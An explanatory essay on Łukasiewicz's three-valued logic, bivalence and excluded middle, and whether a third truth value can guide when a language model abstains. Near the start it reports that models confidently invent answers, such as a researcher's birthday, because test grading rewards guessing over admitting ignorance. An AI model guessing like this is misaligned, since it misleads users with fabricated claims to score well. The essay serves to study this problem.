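# Can a third truth value tell a language model when to abstain?

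## Truth, falsity and the kinds of claim that stay unsettled

In a three-valued logic, a sentence can take a third value besides true and false. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published the first explicit one in 1920 and meant the third value to stand for possibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*. Logicians have since tried such systems on vague words, paradoxes, sentences about things that do not exist, and computations that never return an answer.

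A third truth value might also be useful for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models often make claims without a good basis, and their developers would like them to abstain in those cases. A model that abstains asserts neither a claim nor its negation, which seems much like giving the claim a third value. Whether abstaining and assigning a third value are the same depends on what that value means.

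### Bivalence and excluded middle

A truth value is what a semantics (the part of a logic that interprets its sentences) assigns to a sentence. Classical logic has two truth values, true and false, which logicians often write as 1 and 0. Bivalence is the principle that every sentence that makes a claim is either true or false, and not both. Two related laws are non-contradiction, "not both p and not p", and excluded middle, "p or not p", where p can be any sentence. For example, by excluded middle, either snow is white or it is not.

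Bivalence is the thesis that every sentence is either true or false. Excluded middle is the sentence pattern "p or not p", which does not refer to truth values. The difference hardly matters in classical logic, because bivalence guarantees excluded middle there. If p is true, the first half of "p or not p" is true, and if p is false, the second half is.

The other direction is much less clear, and the usual example is Aristotle's sentence "There will be a sea battle tomorrow". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, he reasoned that if the sentence were true today, today's facts would already settle that the battle will happen, and if it were false, they would settle that it won't. Aristotle thought the battle might or might not happen, so he concluded (on the reading the encyclopedia finds most plausible) that the sentence is neither true nor false. But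 he still accepted "Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not", and even thought it necessary. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* uses T for "it is true that" and describes the position as accepting every instance of p ∨ ¬p but denying T(p) ∨ T(¬p) when p is about an open future.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine dismissed excluded middle without bivalence as a fantasy, and a short argument supports him. Excluded middle says "p or not p". Two further principles seem harmless, that if p, then "p" is true, and that if not p, then "p" is false. Together, these imply that "p" is either true or false, which is bivalence. So anyone who wants excluded middle without bivalence has to reject one of the two principles. Supervaluation, a method that calls a sentence true if it is true on every way of filling in the missing truth values, gives a reason for doing so.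 Łukasiewicz kept the principles and gave up both bivalence and excluded middle.

In *Bivalence and Determinacy*, the philosopher Ian Rumfitt (2018) argues that the step from excluded middle to bivalence only works for a statement that says one thing. If a statement has several equally legitimate readings, Rumfitt counts it as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither if the results are mixed. Such ambiguity is probably more relevant to chatbots than the sea battle is, since people often ask them ambiguous questions.

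Aristotle's point about tomorrow's sea battle was that nothing today makes the sentence "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" true or false, however well informed the speaker is. Such a claim has a truth-value gap, or a gap for short. A gap is different from ignorance, because a speaker may not know whether there was a sea battle yesterday, but "There was a sea battle yesterday" is still true or false, depending on what happened.

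### How a language model asserts and abstains

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns, roughly, which strings of words are likely in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to make it answer better and invent less. The model then generates its response to a question piece by piece. If the response is a flat declarative sentence, the reader takes it as an assertion, but generating it did not require a separate check that it was true.

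In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues partly blame grading, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only raise a model's score, and developers who optimize for such tests end up with models that guess.

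Models abstain in different ways, the simplest of which is a fixed phrase. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to write "I don't know" where the final answer would go, so that a program can find it by exact match. Ordinary chatbots are wordier, so Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of test questions. They count any response that refrains from directly answering, including admissions of ignorance, caveats, remarks about what is wrong with the question, and some partial answers.

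That definition includes responses that commit the speaker to quite a lot. If a user asks when Mary stopped smoking and the chatbot replies that Mary never smoked, it has declined to give a date but has still made a claim about Mary that could be wrong. A narrower definition is more useful for the comparison with logic. A speaker abstains on a claim by committing to neither the claim nor its negation, whatever else the speaker says.

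### Facts that are merely unknown

Kalai's birthday is an example of a fact that the model never learned. Any claim about the date is plainly true or false, and Kalai knows which. But birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer his from other facts about him, the way a speller can work out an unfamiliar word from familiar ones. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a rough lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

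Other facts are unknown to everybody. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be incorrect to assert that a mosquito annoyed Caesar while he was crossing the Rubicon, because we do not know whether one did. Most people would add that one either did or didn't. Anti-realists about the past, whose position the British philosopher Michael Dummett did much to develop, doubt that a statement about the past can be true or false if no evidence could ever bear on it. This is a minority view, and a model can say "nobody knows" about the mosquito without taking a position on it. More training data or a web search could supply the birthday but probably wouldn't help with Caesar.

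### Open and independent questions in mathematics

Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was the obvious example of an open mathematical question. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function's zeros are the inputs at which it equals zero, and the hypothesis is that all the non-trivial ones lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

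On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have also been mathematically proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof.

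On 19 November a careful speaker had to say that nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, and by 21 November could say that it was. On the ordinary view of mathematics, the hypothesis was already true in 1859, because the zeros had always been on the line. Someone who had been writing ½ next to it because it was open would have had to change the ½ to a 1, even though nothing about the zeta function had changed. This suggests that the ½ was a record of what mathematicians knew.

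One nearby sentence did change its truth value: "Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis". A model whose training data end before November 2026, and which cannot search the web, may well go on asserting that sentence. It would then be abstaining on the hypothesis by way of a false statement about it. (The Navier–Stokes problem, another favourite example of an open question, had fallen in September, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, so models are likely to make this mistake about more than one problem.)

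Intuitionists, followers of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, would dispute the story about 1859. They hold that for a mathematical statement to be true is for it to have a proof, so before the hypothesis was proved they would not have agreed that it was either true or false. This does not amount to giving it a third truth value. Intuitionists decline to assert some instances of excluded middle ("p or not p"), but they never deny one, because "It is not the case that p or not p" entails both "not p" and "not not p", which contradict each other. Their attitude is closer to abstaining than to finding that a statement is neither true nor false.

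Some mathematical questions can't be settled from the standard axioms of set theory, assuming those axioms are consistent. One example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value even though the standard axioms don't settle it, and PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, a questionnaire for professional philosophers, includes the question as a standard item. Gödel thought that it does have one and that better axioms might reveal it. On the opposing view, the axioms fit many different universes of sets, the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others, and there is no further fact about which universe is the real one. Rumfitt takes a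 similar view of certain statements of higher set theory, such as "There exists a strongly inaccessible cardinal", a claim about a very large infinite number. If talk about all sets is talk about some standard model of set theory, the claim is false in the smallest such model and true in the next one up, and nothing determines which model the speaker is talking about. Rumfitt therefore holds that bivalence fails because the sentence doesn't say any single thing, and he does not reject excluded middle.

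Even while philosophers disagree about this, a language model can state without hedging that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, because that is a theorem, assuming the axioms are consistent.

### The future

Aristotle's battle stands for any event that present facts may leave open, such as the result of next year's election. Opinion on predictions about such events is more evenly split than on anything in the last two groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* reports that some logicians hold that no such prediction is true, and that others find this unacceptable. Łukasiewicz held the first view, as do the supervaluationists. Rumfitt rejects it and holds that these predictions are bivalent.

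The main problem with denying a truth value to sentences about open future events, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that people are right to assert some of them. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is about an event that could conceivably fail to occur. If all such sentences lack a truth value, this one is not true, and it's hard to explain why people are right to assert it. They would not be right to assert that exactly 3,245 pigeons will walk in Piazza San Marco tomorrow. The difference seems to be the evidence for each prediction. Aristotle himself allowed that one of two opposite predictions may be likelier than the other, even though he thought that neither was true yet. A forecasting model needs to represent that difference in likelihood, and it couldn't if it could only assign the truth value ½ to every open event.

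### Vague words, false presuppositions and paradoxes

Some claims would stay unsettled even with more information about the world. If Bob is a borderline case of "tall", someone could measure him to the millimetre and still not know whether to call him tall. The word seems to have no sharp boundary, and this leads to a paradox in classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a line of people from a ninety-year-old down to a newborn, each born a nanosecond after the one before. If the ninety-year-old is old, and a nanosecond never makes the difference between old and not old, then the newborn is old too.

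Many philosophers avoid the conclusion by denying that borderline claims are true or false. Some give them a third value, some give them degrees of truth, and some use supervaluation. Rumfitt also denies that they are true or false, and rejects reasoning by cases for vague statements. Timothy Williamson, the best-known opponent, holds that "tall" has a sharp boundary but that we cannot know where it lies. If he is right, "Bob is tall" is like the claim about Caesar's mosquito: it is true or false, but we cannot know which.

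"Mary has stopped smoking" and "Mary hasn't stopped smoking" both seem to imply that Mary used to smoke. If she never smoked, this presupposition is false. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this is awkward for classical logic, in which any sentence that follows from both a claim and its negation must be a logical truth. "Mary used to smoke" is not a logical truth. One response, inspired by Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson, is that both sentences are neither true nor false if Mary never smoked.

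Bertrand Russell would have disagreed with Strawson and called "The king of France is bald" false, because on his analysis the sentence means, among other things, that there is a king of France. The choice between the two views makes little difference to how a chatbot should answer, since both philosophers would want it to tell the user that France has no king.

Another example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If it is false, then what it says is the case, so it is true. Saul Kripke developed the view that it is neither, and Graham Priest the view that it is both. Rumfitt describes a way to avoid both answers, on which the contradiction proves that the sentence expresses no thought. It would then be no counterexample to bivalence, which only covers sentences that make a claim. Rumfitt leaves open whether this is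 the best solution. "Neither" has a well-known problem with the variant "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it appears to say. The people in this debate disagree about the sentence's status even though none of them lacks any information about it.

### Value judgements and underspecified questions

"Capital punishment is wrong" is a standard contested judgement. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* lists moral realism versus moral anti-realism among its questions for philosophers. Realists hold that such a judgement is true or false whatever anybody thinks of it. Anti-realists disagree about whether it has a truth value. A. J. Ayer thought it has none, because the sentence expresses an attitude and makes no claim. J. L. Mackie thought that it makes a claim and that this claim is false, as is every other claim that something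 is morally wrong, so his view is compatible with bivalence.

This creates a problem for people who grade abstention, because a model can get credit for abstaining while asserting a disputed theory of ethics. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) has an automatic grader accept a response to a subjective question as abstention if the model says either that there is no single objective answer or that the answer is not known. If the question is about capital punishment, the first reply contradicts moral realism. The second suggests that there is an answer, and Ayer would object to that.

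The last kind is the underspecified question, which comes in two types. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. There is a correct dose, and the owner could find it by weighing the dog. This is ordinary ignorance on the model's part, even though the natural response is to ask for the weight.

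It's different if the user's intent is unclear. If a user asks "When did the war end?" and no context settles which war is meant, the question doesn't yet pick out a particular fact, and "The war ended in 1945" is true on some readings and false on others. Rumfitt's account of statements that say more than one thing fits this case well, and on that account the statement is neither true nor false. Accepting this requires no unusual view of reality, because the statement becomes true or false once the user names the war.

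### Three questions in one

Researchers who test language models have started to separate some of these cases. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to report whether a question lacks a unique answer, because it is ambiguous or leaves something out, or has a unique answer that is beyond the model. The models could not reliably tell the two apart. The paper's distinction differs slightly from the logician's. Ren, Wang and colleagues would put the dog's dose with the ambiguous questions, because they care about whether the model should go back to the user or use a tool.

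For the question of whether a third truth value can tell a model when to abstain, it helps to ask three things separately:

- **What is the claim like?** It may be true, it may be false, or it may have a gap.
- **What does the speaker know?** For a model, this means roughly whether its training and the text in front of it give it a reliable way to the right answer.
- **What should the speaker say?** The options include asserting the claim, denying it, abstaining, and asserting something else about it, for instance that it is independent of the axioms or that it is neither true nor false.

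Whether a claim is true, false or neither, whether anyone knows which, and whether a model should abstain are separate questions. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it was already true in 1959, but nobody knew it then, so abstaining was right. A philosopher convinced by Kripke thinks the liar sentence is neither true nor false, claims to know this, and has no reason to abstain from saying so. Two models with the same 50% chance of being right about a birthday should behave differently if one is taking a test that does not penalize wrong answers and the other is filling in a medical record.

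The symbol ½ alone could be an answer to any of the three questions. Stephen Kleene, whose three-valued tables are nearly the same as Łukasiewicz's, offered two readings of the third value, both quoted in Smith's *Many-Valued Logics* (2010). It can mean "undefined", which is a fact about the claim, or "unknown", in which case Kleene added that the claim may still be true or false. Łukasiewicz, who was thinking about the future, meant the third value to describe the claim itself.

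## Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic

Łukasiewicz (1878–1956) introduced a third truth value to defend free will. In March 1918, he was about to leave the University of Warsaw for a job in the Polish Ministry of Education, and in his farewell lecture he announced "a spiritual war upon all coercion" that limits people's creative activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014), he saw the bivalence of Aristotelian logic as the logical form of this coercion. He told his audience that he had worked out a three-valued system the previous summer. He was then busy with government work until the end of 1919, so he first published the system in 1920, in two very short papers based on talks in Lwów.

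### A prediction about Warsaw

Łukasiewicz gave a compact version of his argument in a 1930 paper, in a passage that Baylis (1936), in *Are Some Propositions Neither True Nor False?*, quotes at length. It resembles Aristotle's argument about the sea battle, but it concerns the sentence "I shall be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of next year" and ends with a third value:

1. He can suppose, without contradiction, that nothing today decides whether he will be in Warsaw then. His presence is therefore possible but not necessary.
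2. If the prediction were true today, his presence would have to be necessary, and if it were false today, his presence would have to be impossible.
3. Both results contradict the supposition, so the prediction is neither true nor false today.
4. It must therefore have a third value, "the possible", which he wrote as ½.

A sentence that is neither true nor false doesn't necessarily have a third value, since it might have no truth value yet. The philosopher Daisuke Kachi, in *Was Łukasiewicz Wrong?*, prefers to read the system this way, with ½ marking the absence of a truth value.

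Baylis noticed that "decided" (*entschieden* in the German) is ambiguous. "Not decided today" could mean that nothing today determines whether Łukasiewicz will be in Warsaw. It could also mean that today it neither is nor is not the case that he will be there, but then he would have assumed his conclusion at the start, making the rest of the argument superfluous. Baylis charitably chose the first reading, which fits a remark two paragraphs earlier in the 1930 paper that defenders of bivalence are determinists and its opponents lean towards indeterminism. Many people would accept the supposition on this reading, and the controversial claim is that a prediction's truth today would make the event necessary.

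Whether a proposition takes Łukasiewicz's third value depends on whether the matter is really open, not on what anyone knows about it. *Łukasiewicz, Bocheński, and Feys*, by Copeland and Markoska-Cubrinovska, quotes a translation of his 1918 lecture, in which he said that "objective possibility" corresponds to possible propositions, as a third thing besides existence and non-being. If causes already at work guarantee that he will be in Warsaw, the prediction that he will be there has the value 1, even if he has no idea that he is going. If the matter is still open, the prediction has the value ½.

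According to Kachi, Łukasiewicz counted past events among the present facts if they still have any effects. This suggests that if a mosquito annoyed Caesar at the Rubicon and every trace of this has disappeared, the sentence reporting it might now get ½ too. It would get ½ because no effects remain, and historians' ignorance would only be a result of that.

### Does truth today make the event necessary?

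The most common objection is that Łukasiewicz made a mistake about necessity. Susan Haack, whose criticism Kachi reports, accused him of going from "Necessarily, if p then q" to "If p, then necessarily q". On the usual understanding of necessity, this inference is invalid. Necessarily, if Anna is a widow, she has been married, but it doesn't follow that she had to get married. Similarly, it is trivially necessary that if "Łukasiewicz will be in Warsaw" is true, then he will be in Warsaw. His argument requires the much stronger claim that if the sentence is true, he can't avoid being there.

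Other critics reached the same conclusion from the nature of truth. William and Martha Kneale held that adding "it is true that" to a prediction adds no assumption about determinism. R. D. Bradley held that truth is timeless, so it makes no sense to ask whether a prediction is true *already*. Łukasiewicz's colleague Stanisław Leśniewski had argued for something like this view in Lwów before Łukasiewicz introduced the third value. Leśniewski held that truth is eternal, and he persuaded Tadeusz Kotarbiński, who had defended the idea that a prediction may gain its truth value only after the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the medieval philosopher William of Ockham had considered a third value, though Łukasiewicz didn't know this, and had concluded that one can believe in freedom without rejecting bivalence.

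Arthur Prior, the logician who invented tense logic, later worked out a version of Ockham's position, which *The Prior Future* (Cresswell 2007) reconstructs. Suppose that time branches after today, and that Łukasiewicz is in Warsaw on one branch and elsewhere on another. "He will be in Warsaw" is true relative to the first branch and false relative to the second, and it is necessary only if it is true relative to every branch that is still open. If he does go to Warsaw, the prediction was true relative to the actual branch, even though he could have stayed away.

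Kachi replies on Łukasiewicz's behalf that these critics have a different concept of truth in mind. On the reading that Prior called Peircean, after the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, "I will be in Warsaw" means that it is already settled that I will be there. If the sentence must meet that condition to be true today, then inferring necessity from truth is not a mistake.

But if "I will be in Warsaw" means that the matter is settled in favour of Warsaw, and it isn't settled, then the sentence looks plainly false. "I will not be in Warsaw", read as "My absence is settled", is false too, so bivalence survives. *A Three-Valued Temporal Logic for Future Contingents* (Akama, Nagata and Yamada 2007) quotes Prior's suggestion that "neither true nor false" may just describe this kind of falsehood. Kachi avoids this by treating settledness as a presupposition, so that an open prediction lacks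 a truth value, as "Mary has stopped smoking" arguably does if Mary never smoked. That position is coherent, but it seems to be a proposal about how to use the future tense, and it gives someone who uses the tense as Ockham did no reason to change.

Garbacz, in *W stronę Łukasiewicza* ("Towards Łukasiewicz"), distinguishes "true" from "true today", so a sentence can be true without being true today. Łukasiewicz's own system does not allow this.

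### The tables

The logical system can be useful even if the argument about Warsaw fails. Logicians call it Ł3. It is truth-functional, which means that the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts. For negation, "not p" is 0 if p is 1, ½ if p is ½, and 1 if p is 0. The other tables are:

| p | q | p or q | p and q | if p then q | p if and only if q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
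| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows without a ½ match classical logic. Only 1 is a designated value, meaning a value good enough to assert. A tautology of Ł3 is a sentence that has the value 1 whatever values its parts have.

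Two rules generate the whole table. Writing v(p) for the value of p and → for "if … then", they are:

v(not p) = 1 − v(p)

v(p → q) = min(1, 1 − v(p) + v(q))

So a conditional is fully true unless the value drops between the "if" part and the "then" part, and in that case it loses as much as the drop. (In 1922 Łukasiewicz used the same rules for systems with more values, including infinitely many.) He defined the remaining connectives from the conditional and a sentence 0 that is always false:

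- "not p" is p → 0
- "p or q" is (p → q) → q
- "p and q" is not (not p or not q)

The definition of "or" gives the larger of the two values. If v(p) is at most v(q), then p → q has the value 1, and 1 → q has the value of q. If v(p) is larger, then p → q has the value 1 − v(p) + v(q), and applying the rule again gives 1 − (1 − v(p) + v(q)) + v(q), which is v(p). By the third definition, "and" gives the smaller value. "If and only if" is the conjunction of the conditionals in both directions.

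Some logicians dislike Łukasiewicz's entry for "not". If "I will go to Warsaw" is ½, then so is "I will not go to Warsaw", and so is "Either I will go to Warsaw or I will not", which Akama and colleagues think should be true. They let the negation of a ½ sentence be true. Kachi (2009), in *Bourne on Future Contingents and Three-Valued Logic*, criticizes a proposal by Craig Bourne that uses their table for "not". With this table, if p is ½, then "not p" is 1 and "not not p" is 0, so a double negation no longer always has the same value as the original sentence. Another reason for Łukasiewicz's entry is that if "not p" were true, p would be false, and p is by assumption not false.

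Łukasiewicz's table makes "if p then q" true when both parts are ½, which is harder to defend. Kachi follows a conjecture by the logician Alasdair Urquhart that Łukasiewicz wanted "if p then p" to be true for every p. In Kleene's strong three-valued logic, or K3, the conditional means "not p or q", so it is ½ when both parts are ½. With that conditional, every sentence built from "not", "and", "or" and "if" is ½ when all its parts are ½, so no such sentence is a tautology.

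An example shows a drawback of Łukasiewicz's choice. Let p be "He is in Warsaw at noon on 21 December" and q be "He is in Lwów at noon on 21 December". Suppose both are open, and consider the sentence "If he is in Warsaw or Lwów, he is not in Lwów", or (p or q) → not q.

- "Not q" has the value 1 − ½ = ½.
- "p or q" has the larger of ½ and ½, which is ½.
- The whole conditional has the value min(1, 1 − ½ + ½) = 1.

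So it is true, but "If he is in Warsaw or Lwów, he *is* in Lwów" also has the value 1 by the same arithmetic. Classical logic makes such a pair true together only when the "if" part is false, which it is not here. Akama and colleagues admit a similar problem in their own system, where "If I will go to Warsaw, then I will eat spaghetti" is true just because both halves are open.

### Axioms and a missing connective

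In 1931 Mordechaj Wajsberg, one of Łukasiewicz's students, found axioms from which all the tautologies of Ł3 follow. In modern notation, with ¬ for "not", they are:

1. p → (q → p)
2. (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r))
3. (¬p → ¬q) → (q → p)
4. ((p → ¬p) → p) → p

The rules of inference are the usual ones. One may replace the letters with any sentences and infer B from A and A → B.

All four axioms are also tautologies of classical logic. The fourth replaces a simpler classical law, (¬p → p) → p, which Łukasiewicz used as an axiom in his 1929 textbook of two-valued logic. When p is ½, ¬p → p has the value 1, so the simpler law has the value of 1 → ½, which is ½. Wajsberg's replacement has the value 1 for all three values of p. It also rules out additional truth values, because it would fail under Łukasiewicz's rules if some sentence had a value strictly between ½ and 1, even though the other three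 axioms would still hold.

The connectives of Ł3 cannot define every three-valued truth table. If all the parts of a sentence are 1 or 0, the rules for "not" and "if" give only 1 or 0, so no combination of them can turn a true sentence into one with the value ½. In 1936 another student, Jerzy Słupecki, added an operator T such that Tp is ½ whatever the value of p. (This T does not mean "it is true that".) Adding T makes every three-valued table definable. The extra axioms are Tp → ¬Tp and ¬Tp → Tp. Together they are contradictory in classical logic, but in Ł3 they ensure that Tp has the same value as its negation.

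### What "possibly" means in Ł3

Kachi thinks that Łukasiewicz's main aim was broader than refuting determinism. He wanted a logic in which "possibly" and "necessarily" are truth-functional, like "not". In 1930 he listed three principles that such a logic should respect:

- If it is not possible that p, then not p.
- If one supposes that not p, then on that supposition it is not possible that p.
- For some p, it is possible that p and also possible that not p.

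No two-valued table for "possibly" satisfies all of these principles. One of p and not p is false, so if both are possible, some false sentence is possible. But one of the principles, the one about supposing that not p, rules out the possibility of any false sentence. In 1920 Łukasiewicz had made much the same point with principles that together imply "p if and only if not p", which is absurd with two values but true in Ł3 if p is ½.

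In 1921 Alfred Tarski, then a student of Łukasiewicz, found that "possibly p" can be defined in Ł3 as "if not p, then p". Under Ł3's rule for conditionals, this is true exactly when p is at least as true as its negation, so its value is 1 if p is 1 or ½, and 0 if p is 0. In classical logic, "if not p, then p" has the same value as p. Ł3 had to lose the law (¬p → p) → p because, under Tarski's definition, it would mean that whatever is possible is true.

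"Necessarily p" then means "not possibly not p", and has the value 1 if p has the value 1, and 0 otherwise. "Possibly p" and "necessarily p" are always true or false, even if p is neither. We can therefore truly state in this system that a matter is open, by saying that neither p nor its negation is necessary.

The definition of "possibly" makes some contradictions possible. Let p be the prediction about Warsaw, with the value ½. Then "not p" is ½, and so is "p and not p". Since "possibly" turns ½ into 1, the sentence "Possibly, Łukasiewicz will be in Warsaw and not be in Warsaw" is true. Woleński (2019), in *Many-Valueness and Modality*, credits the objection to the Swiss philosopher Ferdinand Gonseth and finds the result radically at odds with our elementary intuitions. This is a serious problem for Ł3 because the example uses ½ exactly as Łukasiewicz intended.

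Contradictions are the worst case, but the problem is more general. In Ł3, if p is possible and q is possible, then "p and q" is possible, so if he might be in Warsaw and might be in Lwów, he might be in both at the same moment. Changing the table for "and" wouldn't help much. If two ½ sentences had a false conjunction, then "He will be in Warsaw and it will rain in Lwów" would be false merely because both halves are open, and so would "He will be in Warsaw and he will be in Warsaw". Those two conjunctions should be ½ and the impossible one should be false, but a truth table must give all three the same value because each joins two ½ sentences.

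### Prior's defence and the four-valued system

Prior defended the three-valued logic in a 1953 paper, *Three-Valued Logic and Future Contingents*. According to Kachi, Prior stressed that Łukasiewicz could give "possibly" a truth table only because he was not using the word in the logician's usual sense. Given the argument about Warsaw, "possibly p" presumably means something like "It is not yet settled that p is false". The awkward sentence then means that the falsity of a contradiction is not yet settled, rather than that a contradiction could come true.

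That is better, but it still seems wrong, because whatever Łukasiewicz does next December, it is settled today that he will not both be in Warsaw and not be there. Prior himself seems to have become less satisfied. In 1967 he called it "a little vexing" that nobody had satisfactorily formalized the view that open predictions are neither true nor false. Cresswell traces the dissatisfaction to "and", because a conjunction of two such predictions may be false, while the table makes it neither true nor false.

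Łukasiewicz answered the objection in 1953 with an example about whole numbers. He argued that the conditional "if possibly n is even and possibly n is not even, then possibly n is both" can never fail, because 4 is not possibly odd and 5 is not possibly even, so its two conditions are never true together. Woleński rejects this, mainly because "n is even" is not a complete sentence until n stands for a particular number, and then it is already settled whether n is even, while the objection was about matters that are still open.

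By then Łukasiewicz had other reasons to be unhappy with Ł3. "Necessarily, if p then p" is a theorem of Ł3, and he had come to think that no statement of necessity should be a theorem. *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility* (Simons, 2014) quotes him as saying that "true propositions are simply true without being necessary". He took one of his examples from W. V. Quine. If it is a theorem that everything is necessarily identical with itself, then 9 is necessarily 9, and since 9 was then the number of planets, it seems to follow that there had to be nine planets.

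His replacement, also from 1953, has four values and two "possibly" operators. Each value can be treated as a pair of classical values. True is (1, 1), false is (0, 0), and the two values in between are (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Not", "and", "or" and "if" work classically on each member separately. One "possibly" changes the second member to 1, and the other changes the first to 1.

Suppose that "The coin will land heads" is (1, 0). Then "It will not land heads" is (0, 1). The "possibly" that changes the second member makes the heads sentence true, and the other "possibly" makes its negation true, but neither makes both true. This matches Łukasiewicz's remark in his last book that the possibility of throwing heads differs from the possibility of not throwing heads and needs a different word. "Heads and not heads" is (0, 0), which neither "possibly" can turn into (1, 1), so Gonseth's problem does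 not arise.

The problem with Warsaw and Lwów remains, though. If he might also be in Kraków at noon, and all three predictions are open, each has the value (1, 0) or (0, 1), so at least two of them have the same value. Their conjunction has that value too, so it is possible in the same sense as they are. The system therefore still allows that he might be in two cities at once. It has other strange theorems, for instance that if a sentence and its negation are both possible in the same sense, then every sentence is possible in that sense.

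The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general view that Łukasiewicz's four-valued system is not really a logic of possibility, and attributes this mainly to his requirement that "possibly" be truth-functional. The standard approach today drops that requirement and keeps bivalence. "Possibly p" is true if p is true in at least one of the relevant possible worlds, so he can be in Warsaw in one world and in Lwów in another without being in both in any world. Łukasiewicz defended the four-valued system until he died in 1956. It includes every tautology of classical logic, so "Either I will be in Warsaw or I will not" is true in it, whatever the value of "I will be in Warsaw".

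## Which theorems and proof methods fail without bivalence

A logic can give up bivalence and still keep every classical theorem, as Łukasiewicz's four-valued system does. His three-valued system, Ł3, keeps many of them but loses excluded middle, and with it some of the most common proof methods in mathematics.

What a many-valued logic loses depends on its tables and on its designated values. A sentence is a tautology if it has a designated value whatever the values of its letters. An argument is valid if its conclusion has a designated value in every case in which all its premises do, and logicians then say that the premises entail the conclusion. In Ł3, where only 1 is designated, a valid argument never leads from premises valued 1 to a conclusion valued ½ or 0, but if a premise is only ½, the conclusion may well be 0. One can check any argument by going through the cases, of which there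 are three for one letter, nine for two and 27 for three. (Thanks to Wajsberg's axioms, "theorem" and "tautology" apply to the same sentences in Ł3.)

### Excluded middle and its relatives

A law fails in Ł3 if its value is below 1 in even one case. Five well-known classical laws fail when p is ½ and q, if the law contains it, is 0. With these values, p → q is ½.

| Law | In symbols | Value if p = ½ and q = 0 |
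|---|---|---|
| Excluded middle | p ∨ ¬p | max(½, ½) = ½ |
| Non-contradiction | ¬(p ∧ ¬p) | 1 − min(½, ½) = ½ |
| "If p implies not p, then not p" | (p → ¬p) → ¬p | (½ → ½) → ½ = 1 → ½ = ½ |
| Contraction | (p → (p → q)) → (p → q) | (½ → ½) → ½ = 1 → ½ = ½ |
| Peirce's law | ((p → q) → p) → p | (½ → ½) → ½ = 1 → ½ = ½ |

These are all failures of excluded middle. Łukasiewicz defined "p or q" as (p → q) → q. Substituting ¬p for q turns p ∨ ¬p into (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which is "If p implies not p, then not p." By the same definition, contraction is p ∨ (p → q), and Peirce's law is (p → q) ∨ p. If q is always false, p → q is equivalent to ¬p, so both laws become excluded middle. Non-contradiction is equivalent to excluded middle by De Morgan's laws and double negation, which hold in Ł3.

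Non-contradiction fails in Ł3, but nobody can correctly assert a contradiction, because "p and not p" never gets above ½. If p is ½, nobody can correctly assert the denial of the contradiction either.

Contraction is less familiar, although people often use it without noticing. It lets someone who has used the assumption p twice state it only once. This fails in Ł3. Suppose it is open whether Łukasiewicz will be in Warsaw, so "he is in Warsaw" has the value ½. "If he is in Warsaw, then if he is in Warsaw, 2 + 2 = 5" is true, because its antecedent and the inner conditional both have the value ½. But "If he is in Warsaw, 2 + 2 = 5" has only the value ½.

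One might hope that classical tautologies at least never become false. The Open Logic Project's *Three-valued Logics*, a textbook chapter, gives a counterexample:

¬(p → ¬p) ∨ ¬(¬p → p)

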